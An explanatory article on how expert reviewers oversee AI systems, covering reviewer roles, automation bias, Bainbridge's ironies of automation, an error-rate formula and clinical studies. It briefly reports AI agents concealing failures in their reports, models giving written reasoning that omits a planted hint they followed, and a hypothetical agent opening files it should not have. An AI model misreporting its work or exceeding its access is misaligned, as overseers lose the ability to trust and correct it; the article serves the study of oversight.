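# Experts as reviewers of AI decisions: their roles, their training and their responsibility for what they sign

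## What does it mean for an expert to oversee an AI system at work?

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to monitor an AI system's output and actions, and to correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Organisations rely on it where AI systems draft work that professionals used to produce themselves, such as medical reports, benefit decisions and exam grades. The reviewer is a subject expert who checks the system's output or actions and can change or stop them. Review often ends in a sign-off, in which a named person records that they approve the work and accept responsibility for it.

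An expert can sign off on an AI system's work without overseeing it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation assigns to particular people, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a signature counts as oversight only if the person signing has examined the work and could have refused to approve it.

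### From an X-ray to a signature

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how three Chinese hospitals handled chest X-rays in a trial with 296 patients. A separate computer running the AI system Janus-Pro-CXR receives the image and a basic patient history and drafts a radiology report. A junior radiologist with one to three years' experience pastes the draft into the hospital's reporting software. These steps take about three seconds in total. The junior radiologist then reads the image and edits the draft. A senior radiologist reviews the report, revises it if necessary and signs it electronically. The signed report enters the hospital's information system for other doctors to use, and the patient can read it in an app or collect a printout.

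The case involves three roles. A user works with the AI system's output, as the junior radiologist does with the draft. A reviewer judges whether the output is right. A signatory is responsible for the output once it leaves the department. The senior radiologist is both reviewer and signatory, and the junior radiologist also does some reviewing, because editing a draft requires judging it. Gaube and colleagues also describe these as roles and say that one person may fill several.

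Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, followed radiologists in live practice at Northwestern Medicine, a health system with 12 hospitals. A single radiologist verified, edited and finalised each AI draft, and other clinicians then based treatment decisions on the finished text. The radiologists took 159.8 seconds per study on average with a draft, against 189.2 without one. Colleagues who rated a sample of the reports blind found no difference in clinical accuracy.

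A second reviewer adds protection, but the AI draft can affect what that reviewer sees. In the Chinese trial, junior radiologists diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of cases with AI drafts and 36.1% without them. Some of those with drafts stated tentative findings as firm ones, writing "bilateral bronchitis" where they might have written "possible bilateral bronchitis". Bai and colleagues regard this as a gain in confidence, and expert raters scored the assisted reports higher (4.36 against 4.12 out of five). But the extra diagnoses could include false ones as well as cases that the other group missed. The word "possible" also helps a senior radiologist by showing where a colleague hesitated.

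An expert's sign-off can also be required before an AI system's output is released. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes an AI system that interviews patients but may not give them individual medical advice. The system drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A physician reviews the case, makes edits and must explicitly authorise the message before the patient receives it.

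Two organisations shape what all these people can do. The developer makes the AI system or puts it on the market (EU law says "provider"), and the deployer uses it in its own work, as a hospital does. The developer largely decides what information the system can show a reviewer, while the deployer controls the reviewer's workload and powers. Either may expect too much of the reviewer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The system sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its developers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it.

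### What the reviewer is judging

In radiology the reviewer judges a final answer and has the image to test it against. That is a comparatively favourable position.

Review is harder when the AI system is an agent, meaning that it carries out many steps of a task using software tools, with little human direction. An agent in a benefits office might search several databases, fill in a form and send it before anyone reads its closing summary. The summary and the form could both be correct even though the agent opened files it should not have. So the reviewer also has to judge how the agent did the task, which requires a record of its steps and, ideally, a chance to stop them. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time review may not be feasible where several models or agents interact.

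Sometimes an expert has to judge a rule that the system will apply many times. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise students' grades based on their school's past results. According to the EDPS, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds fared worst. Someone checking one student's grade might have found nothing odd, because the unfairness showed up across thousands of grades. A reviewer therefore needed aggregate figures and some authority over the rule.

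### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

Many AI systems also supply a written explanation of how they reached an answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Reviewing the explanation is no substitute for reviewing the answer, because a language model generates both as text, and the explanation is not a record of the computation. It can contain errors of fact or logic. It can also be sensible in every line and still have little to do with the process that produced the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects that process.

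*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) illustrates the problem with a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will do well on multiple-choice exams. But if the correct answer in a case depends on a subtle sign in the heart tracing, a student who gets it right from the memorised pattern hasn't used that sign, and will get it wrong when the pattern changes.

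Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested for this by changing clinical details in exam questions. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When "acute" was changed to "chronic", a small Llama model still reasoned about the acute condition and gave the same answer. Across eleven models whose reasoning the team could read, the written reasoning did not mention the edit and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of such cases. Two clinicians judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of the edited questions they checked, so an unchanged answer was not in itself a mistake. The failure to mention the change is more informative than the unchanged answer. Corrupting the written reasoning also barely changed accuracy. The eleven models were small, so the percentage is a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

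Larger models have shown a related weakness. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues gave 100 medical exam questions to leading 2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and added a line saying that one of the wrong options was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Anthropic's model mentioned the added line in about half of its explanations, and the other two almost never did. In a separate test, the researchers blanked out the passages of the question that the model's reasoning had cited, one at a time. Only about a tenth of the removals changed the answer, although an answer based on several passages might stay the same when any one of them is removed.

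*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a reasonable objection to experiments of this kind. It argues that an explanation compresses the process behind an answer and shouldn't be expected to list every influence, so one that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. This distinction affects what one concludes about the models, but it matters much less to a reviewer, because the missing influence may be the one that decided the case. A reviewer can still use written reasoning as a list of claims to check against the patient's record or the case file, but not as a substitute for those documents.

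A clear explanation can make an expert's decisions less accurate. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments with the help of machine recommendations. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation.

### Five conditions for effective review

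*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises work by Sterz and colleagues, who hold that reviewers are effective only if they have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, have control over their own conduct (they must not be exhausted, for instance) and intend to do the job properly. In a working organisation, the means and the knowledge break down into five conditions: knowledge of the subject, knowledge of the system's limits, access to the evidence, time, and authority to refuse. Reviews have failed for lack of each of these.

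Subject knowledge is the most obvious requirement for overseeing an AI system. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate AI answers to 30 medical questions from a public forum. The physicians rated some models clearly higher than others, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. For one model, laypeople found the answers harder to understand when physicians found them more accurate and complete. The groups were small, but a reviewer without medical training would evidently have had trouble telling a better answer from a worse one.

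An expert in a field may still know too little about the system they oversee. Boeing 737 MAX pilots knew how to fly, but the EDPS notes that they had inadequate training on MCAS, an automatic system that adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. They hesitated or struggled to override it, which contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019.

Access to the evidence means access to the material the AI system worked from. In 2024 Nabla, which sells a tool that transcribes and summarises medical visits, said that the tool erased the original audio for data safety reasons, as ABC News reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*. A doctor who doubted a sentence in the transcript therefore had only memory to check it against. Nabla describes a safeguard in which a language model checks each fact in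 the note against the transcript and the patient's context. This can catch a note that departs from the transcript, but it offers little protection when the transcript itself is wrong.

The best-known case of experts having too little time to review decisions comes from the health insurer Cigna. Former employees told ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, that a computer flagged mismatches between diagnoses and procedures, and that company doctors then signed denials in batches without seeing patient records. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, according to Becker's summary of the investigation, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. The Cigna Group says the tool is simple sorting technology that matches codes and involves no AI or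 algorithms. But a doctor can't form a medical judgment in 1.2 seconds, whatever kind of software flagged the claim. Less extreme time limits also cause problems. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI system had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating.

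The last condition is the authority to refuse. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Staff could formally reject or change what the algorithm proposed, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above.

Even with all five in place, review depends on what the organisation rewards. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff in theory had the power and understanding to override a notice. The EDPS attributes their failure to do so to performance targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. Faas and colleagues add that dull or frustrating review work can make people less willing to do it carefully.

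Well-meaning reviewers are still prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, even against contrary evidence. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends that when people rely this heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself. The opposite mistake is a false override, in which a reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong one. How often experts make each mistake has to be measured, and the rates vary a good deal between tasks.

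### The older problem of supervising machines

Engineers and psychologists knew most of these difficulties from factories and aircraft long before language models. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of them in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants with examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argued that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them all the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection of difficult jobs, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

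Automation also makes people worse at those jobs. Manual skill declines without practice, and people develop knowledge of a process by using it and seeing the results. An operator who has spent months monitoring may have only a novice's skill when something goes wrong and the plant needs a better operator than usual. Operators also need to know the current state of the process, which is why those on manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift. Bainbridge suspected that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills. Studies of AI are now part of the evidence on deskilling, the loss of a professional skill after a machine takes over the task.

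Experiments dating back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens on a display. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a person has an "impossible task" when monitoring a computer that decides faster and weighs more factors than they can. The person cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge, at what Bainbridge called a "meta-level", whether its decisions look acceptable. Yet the organisation installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task, so it is unclear whose view should prevail when the two differ.

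The argument applies most directly to fast agents, to systems that weigh more evidence than any reviewer could read, and to workplaces where the employer sets a pace too fast for the reviewer to look again. It is weaker when reviewers have time. A radiologist can look at a still image again and a lawyer can look up a case, unlike an operator who has to stabilise a chemical reactor in the meantime. Bainbridge accepted that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers.

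Bainbridge proposed several remedies, including a short period of manual control in each shift, practice on simulators, and computers that make decisions by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this makes them less efficient. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies persisted. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend the idea to remedies such as training and written procedures, which can also worsen the problem they are meant to solve. Bainbridge had already noticed that organisations train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their own intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover. Bainbridge also suggests that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require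 the greatest investment in training. An employer whose AI system seldom errs will be tempted to spend less on its reviewers, even though they will have few errors to learn from.

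## What jobs do expert reviewers do?

Companies often promise "a human in the loop" when an AI system makes decisions. Hodge (2026) points out in *Don’t overestimate the value of 'human in the loop' for AI governance* that this leaves open which human, and whether it should be one person. Experts who oversee AI systems do at least six jobs. They approve individual cases, give second readings, handle cases that the system refers to a person, audit samples, write the standards for judging outputs, and supervise agents. Experts in each job see the system differently and miss different mistakes.

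### Six roles in a claims department

A hypothetical health insurer uses an AI system that reads each claim, the patient's record and the policy, then recommends paying the claim, denying it or referring it to a person. The insurer pays routine claims automatically but requires a doctor to approve every denial.

| Role | What the person sees | What they decide and record | What they are likely to miss |
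|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Each proposed denial and the patient's record | Whether to deny the claim, with a signature and a reason for any override | Claims the system wrongly paid; trends across colleagues' cases |
| Second reader | The same claim, ideally before seeing the first opinion | Whether they agree, in a separate opinion | Errors that come from evidence both readers share |
| Handler of referred cases | Claims the system marks as uncertain, and appeals | The outcome and the reasons for it | Confident mistakes that nobody appeals |
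| Auditor | A sample of closed claims, and error rates over time | Whether the system is still accurate enough to use, with the error counts | Rare errors outside the sample; faults in the standard itself |
| Standards writer | Policy terms, medical guidance, audit results and complaints | The rule and its exceptions, with the reasons for each change | Unusual cases that the rule does not fit |
| Supervisor of agents | A log of the agent's steps and its requests for permission | What the agent may do and when to stop it, with each permission given or refused | Steps missing from the log; medical errors, if the supervisor is not a doctor |

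Suppose the system denies an expensive drug because the policy requires patients to try a cheaper one first. The patient has tried it, but only a letter from a previous doctor mentions this. The approver has the best chance of catching the error if they open the record instead of relying on the system's summary. A second reader may catch it too, unless they work from the same summary. The handler of referred cases will see the claim only if the system's confidence was low or the patient appeals, and the auditor will see it only if it falls in the sample. A supervisor might notice that an agent never opened the letter.

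A slow rise in errors is harder for the approver to see. Suppose a large hospital changes the layout of its records, the system starts to overlook past treatments, and the share of denials that are wrong rises from 2% to 4% over six months. An approver who reads 50 denials a day would go from seeing about one wrong denial a day to two, and might put the extra one down to chance even after catching both. An auditor who tracks error rates by month and by hospital could see the change if the sample is large enough. The change would also show up in the approvers' overrides if someone counted them across the department.

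Both the approver and the auditor can miss a badly written rule, because the system may apply it perfectly. Suppose the insurer pays for more than 12 physiotherapy sessions only if the patient's record shows improvement. That may be reasonable for a knee injury, but a patient with a progressive disease may need physiotherapy just to avoid getting worse. An approver who checks only whether the denial follows the rule will sign it. An auditor who scores decisions against the rule will count the denial as correct, so such denials won't raise the error rate, however many patients lose treatment. The person who handles appeals is more likely to notice the problem, after seeing several such patients in a few weeks, but only the standards writer can change the rule. The insurer therefore needs a way for the appeals handler to report such problems to the standards writer.

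Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers along similar lines. Real-time reviewers correct single outputs, systemic reviewers watch performance over many cases and can have the system redesigned or retrained, and compliance reviewers enforce legal and contractual duties. Their example is an AI system that scores recorded job interviews. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager can check one recording and ignore the score. A technician can see whether scores are shifting for a whole group, and a compliance officer judges whether the pattern is unfair. The example also showed a risk that responsibility would be blurred between two people who both had oversight duties. A second reader creates the same risk if each doctor assumes the other has opened the record.

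Standards writers also have to deal with the fact that even a numerical standard leaves room for judgment. Johann Laux, who researches human oversight at the Oxford Internet Institute, gave an example on the institute's podcast in February 2026. A developer requires that the selection rate for women be at least 80% of the rate for men. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system proposes interviewing four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the shortlist fails, although a manager might well think it fair. With four men on the list, the rule requires a fourth woman. Ali Shah of the consulting firm Accenture replied that organisations now start from their own goals and values, and that technical teams no longer set the metrics. If so, standards writers need to know the business as well as the statistics. When an insurer writes its rules in formal logic for a computer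 to apply, an expert also has to check that the formal version matches the original rules.

Reviewers who handle referred cases depend on how those cases are selected. Shah described an Accenture client, an insurer that is redesigning human review so that it can use AI agents to process claims. Independent AI systems help check whether the insurer has understood what a customer said, and human reviewers use the results to decide which risks need more staff. According to Shah, customers whose first language was not English got help faster. But Shah gave no error rates, and Accenture has an interest in describing such projects favourably because it sells them. If the agent and the checking system misread a claim in the same way, the claim would never reach a person.

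### How a user becomes a reviewer

A reviewer's job is to look for mistakes that a user might notice only by chance. Before a user can do this job, an organisation has to change several things about their work.

The insurer should first write a job description that lists the faults doctors should look for in a denial and the concerns they should pass on to the auditor or the standards writer. Doctors also need the authority to hold a denial without asking a manager, and protected time for review so that it does not compete with a target for closed claims.

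The employer must then measure how accurately reviewers work. Safahi (2026), in *A Human in the Loop Is Not in Charge*, recalls fraud and compliance reviewers in the payments industry who were allowed to stop a transaction but in practice had almost no power to. Their employers measured throughput, every hold brought a complaint, and nobody thanked them for a stop that turned out to be right. They read the first case of the morning carefully, glanced at the fortieth and approved the hundredth by reflex. This is one person's recollection, without figures, but it describes conscientious people responding sensibly to their incentives. A better measure would combine the catch rate (the share of the system's errors that a reviewer notices and corrects) with the number of false overrides. Counting overrides alone would reward reviewers for changing correct decisions.

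Written instructions are not enough. Laux imagines an employer who gives a reviewer two sheets of paper explaining that errors and bias are bad, then records that the reviewer has been instructed. To learn whether the instructions work, the employer would have to test the reviewer afterwards, which takes more time and money. Vincze (2026), in *Who’s in control of your business?*, similarly argues that a company should be able to name the owner of each AI application and produce evidence that someone checks its outputs.

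### What happened when graders became reviewers

People given a new job title tend to keep doing their old job. Faas and colleagues saw this in their workshops on overseeing an AI grader. The 12 participants, six from computer science and six from psychology, had graded student work before but had little or no experience of using AI for it. They worked in groups of three, each meeting for two two-hour sessions. In the first session, they checked marks that OpenAI's o4-mini model had given to answers from two university courses, then discussed what would have helped them. In the second, they designed a better screen on paper.

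Participants who tried to check every answer graded each one themselves and compared marks. "You still had to read everything," one psychologist complained. Another participant knew the task was oversight but went back to grading out of habit because the answers looked like an ordinary pile of exams.

On reflection, the groups preferred to check only some of the answers, but they disagreed about which. Some would look at answers with zero or full marks, or at unusual ones, because they expected the AI system to do worse there. Others would look at students who might fail because of a grading error. Some chose answers that were easy or fun to check. A participant who had mostly checked answers with full marks felt bad about only taking points away, while one who had tried to save students from failing unfairly had a better experience. Each choice misses some kinds of error. A reviewer who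 looks only at failing students, for instance, will not find marks that are too generous.

Faas and colleagues identified four needs. Participants wanted to understand their role, to understand the AI system's abilities and how it reached its decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with colleagues and with the AI system itself. Two groups designed screens with no accept or reject button for individual answers, only a button to finish the whole task. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them. Another group added a "Board of Shame" where graders could share odd answers. The researchers turned the results into 12 points for designers to consider, such as varied work, feedback and a manageable workload. They warn that these can conflict. For example, a human-like AI assistant may make the work more sociable but also make the reviewer more biased.

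The study did not measure how many grading errors people caught, so it can't show whether the new screens would help them catch more. Leaving out the accept button would suit some roles better than others. The participants had started as approvers and, in effect, redesigned the job as an auditor's. That could work for exam grades, where a reviewer can judge the system from a selection of answers, but a radiologist who has to sign every report can't check only a selection.

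### Supervising an agent

Someone who supervises an AI agent has to judge the agent's steps as well as its result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents make this very hard. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new experiment.

One problem is that an agent's supervisor is often also its user. A claims handler who gives a file to an agent wants to get the file settled, but must also judge whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate, and foresee its possible consequences. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the roles, so that the person overseeing the agent gains nothing from approving its output.

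An agent can also ask for approval too often. The insurer's agent might ask for permission to open a pharmacy record, email a hospital, update the file and send a denial letter. After many harmless requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. The paper suggests setting limits within which the agent can act without asking, and using batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together. Batch review works well for steps the insurer can undo, such as drafting letters, which a doctor can read the next morning. But a patient who has already received a denial may have cancelled treatment, so the agent should need approval before it sends one.

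The record can grow faster than anyone can read it. It may contain the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it used, the instructions it gave them and its exchanges with other software, yet still not show why the agent changed its plan. People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A reviewer at the insurer would be taking a similar shortcut if they read the agent's closing summary and assumed that it matched the log. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking such summaries against the raw log because agents sometimes conceal failures in their reports.

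Careless approvals could also make later versions of a system harder to oversee. If a developer trains the system on approvals as a sign of good work, tired reviewers will reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop but do not show that it has happened.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This difference makes search engines a poor guide to whether people will adapt to agents, though it doesn't prove that they can't. They concede that better logs and explanations would help, but an interface cannot by itself remove the fatigue of a long session or supply knowledge that the reviewer lacks.

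Supervisors may need other AI systems to keep up with the agents they oversee. Laux says that agents work too fast for people to monitor meaningfully without technical help. Gregor Stewart, chief AI officer at the security company SentinelOne, told Fortune (2026) that there can be so much work to audit "that you can't truly be accountable". Another executive in the article recommends using a separate AI system for the checking, so that no system checks its own output. The supervisor must then also judge how far to trust the second system.

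### Subject experts or oversight specialists?

Most of these jobs seem to require someone who knows the subject. In the test of AI answers to medical questions, for instance, physicians could tell better models from worse ones, but laypeople could not. Jarrahi (2026), in *What Happens to Domain Expertise as AI Expands Across Domains?*, argues that AI has made knowledge work easier to produce but not easier for experts to understand and verify. If so, experts' time limits how much work can be reviewed, and it makes sense to ask whether someone else could do part of the reviewing.

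The alternative is an oversight specialist trained to detect AI failures. Specialists could make up for some weaknesses of subject experts. The graders in the workshops knew their subject well but still spent their time redoing the AI system's work. Maxine Setiawan, also of Accenture, points out that recruiters who use a hiring tool are far removed from its developers and may not know how to spot its errors. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experts can also trust a system too much when a task is slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language.

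Neither Gaube and colleagues nor Faas and colleagues compared the two kinds of reviewer on the same task, so the choice between them depends largely on what each job requires. A specialist with no medical training could track the insurer's error rates or notice that an agent had opened the wrong file, but could not reliably judge whether a patient needs a drug. That suggests using doctors for approvals, second readings and appeals, and specialists for much of the auditing and agent supervision, with a doctor available for medical questions. The person who writes the standards needs help from both doctors and specialists.

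Banks already have a version of this arrangement, which Shah says they are adapting to newer kinds of AI. Under their "three lines of defence", the business unit that uses a model manages its risks, a separate risk team challenges it, and internal auditors check the work of both. In air traffic control, another example from Gaube and colleagues, controllers check the AI system's predictions for their own sector, while supervisors monitor the system and the controllers' workload across several sectors. Both have the authority to override the system, which can cause trouble if it is unclear who should act.

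Some experts would move people away from checking. Career Ahead Online reports the argument that human verification is essential in certain contexts, but that organisations should not base responsible AI on supervision that does not scale. On this view, they should instead develop people who can design and operate AI systems and set suitable limits for them. The same article reports a warning from experts at *MIT Sloan Management Review* that organisations without skilled human oversight may become unable to challenge their AI systems' output. These positions overlap, because whoever sets the limits for the claims system has to know enough medicine to see what is wrong with the physiotherapy rule, and people usually acquire that knowledge by handling cases.

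## How often do experts catch an AI system's mistakes?

Human review can leave an organisation with more errors than its AI system made on its own. This happens when reviewers introduce more errors by changing correct outputs than they fix.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose an AI system gets a share *e* of its outputs wrong. A reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct outputs. The error rate after review is:

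*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer introduces.

If *e* = 5%, *c* = 60% and *f* = 4%, the AI system makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 outputs. The reviewer corrects 30 of them and misses 20, but also introduces errors into 38 of the 950 correct outputs. That leaves 58 errors, so review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.8%, even though the reviewer caught most of the mistakes and left 96% of the correct outputs alone.

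Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. Put another way, the catch rate divided by the false override rate must exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*. That ratio climbs steeply as the AI system improves:

| AI system's error rate | How many times larger than the false override rate the catch rate must be | False override rate below which a 60% catch rate helps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 15% |
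| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% |

A reviewer who improves the work of a weak system may therefore worsen the work of a strong one, with no change in skill.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but they are seldom equally bad. A hospital may accept several needless follow-up scans to find one more cancer. In that case, it should multiply each term by a weight for how serious that kind of error is before comparing the totals.

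### Two standards of success

The formula compares reviewed work with the AI system's unreviewed output. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, set out two standards for judging oversight. The first requires the expert and the AI system together to do better than the AI system alone. The second requires them to do no worse than the expert working alone. The first standard matters to an organisation deciding whether it needs a reviewer, and the second to one deciding whether to introduce the AI system.

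Doctors who use an AI system can do as well as unaided doctors and still do much worse than the system alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

A similar gap appears across a much larger set of experiments. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 results that also included the AI system's score on its own, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The same researchers had found this pattern in 2024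 with mostly older kinds of AI. The experiments cover creative work as well as decisions, and their results vary widely, so the averages are a poor guide to any one workplace. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

Experts using AI can still do much better than current practice. Sánchez cites a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, in which breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, found 5.0. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%. Results like these give a deployer good reason to use the system, even if its radiologists might not catch a faulty system's mistakes.

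### The Marburg trial

Schlicker and colleagues tested what happens when an AI system becomes faulty. Their 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds in four blocks of ten and classified each as normal or abnormal with the system's help. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last.

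Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others had to listen and record their own answer before they saw the recommendation. They could then listen again before giving a final answer. Their first answers showed how well people did unaided.

The participants' average accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, the AI system was right nine times out of ten and the participants did worse than it did, so they failed the first standard. To score that low, they must have rejected nearly a tenth of its correct recommendations, even if they never caught its one mistake. In the other three blocks, when the system was bad, they did better than it but worse than unaided participants, so they failed the second standard.

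The independent first judgement did not help. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so a participant's accuracy was also their catch rate. It was 65% among those who saw the recommendation first and 52% among those who had already committed to an answer. The second group's unaided accuracy had not declined over the four blocks, but they gave up correct answers when the AI system disagreed. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made participants doubt themselves rather than the system. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI system.

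After the experiment, only six of the 48 people mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

Only 11 of the participants the paper calls "physicians" were experienced doctors. Another 19 were doctors still in training, and 18 were final-year medical students. The results did not differ by experience, but a real difference would be hard to detect with so few senior doctors.

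The last block is also hard to interpret. The researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had broken down. They say they cannot tell whether the wrong advice or the mismatch caused the low scores. The mismatch alone seems unlikely to have caused them, because unaided answers held up on the same material. A real system would probably not break down within 40 cases, and a doctor would normally have a patient to examine. But doctors on a ward are often tired and short of time.

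### Does experience protect reviewers?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness among radiologists. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

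| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' practice, according to *AI bias may impair accuracy*, a summary from the Radiological Society of North America. They caught wrong suggestions at more than twice the rate of the inexperienced group, but still missed over half of them. They also departed from nearly a fifth of the right ones. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the formula gives a final error rate of about 38% for the inexperienced radiologists and 29% for the very experienced ones, who barely improved on the supposed AI system's 30%. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment has no unaided error rates for comparison.

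Experts have resisted bad advice much better in some other studies. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast scans, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. About half of the estimates were badly wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases with a sound estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. Accuracy hardly changed among those in their last two years (90.7% and 89.3%), who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. When the estimate was wrong, these senior residents' median confidence in it fell from five out of five to one, while the junior residents' fell only from four to three.

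Three more years of training can hardly have made these residents better than the veterans in the 2023 mammography experiment, so the task must explain much of the difference. The wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the written description already listed the signs that contradicted them. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had to find the signs themselves and choose an exact category. This was hard enough that they often disagreed even with correct suggestions.

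How often experts catch a mistake also depends on whether the AI system raises a false alarm or overlooks something. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in brain scans. When the AI system marked harmless features as aneurysms, inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable seven times out of 30, compared with 19 without the false marks. The very experienced readers did so 19 times both with and without the false marks.

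Experts do much worse when the AI system fails to flag a problem. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, covers an experiment led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten mammogram readers examined 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For cancers the tool missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely. Yet where the tool marked healthy tissue, readers correctly cleared more cases than they had unaided (39% against 21%). Reviewers can examine a false mark and reject it, but to find a missed cancer they have to search the whole image as if the tool were not there.

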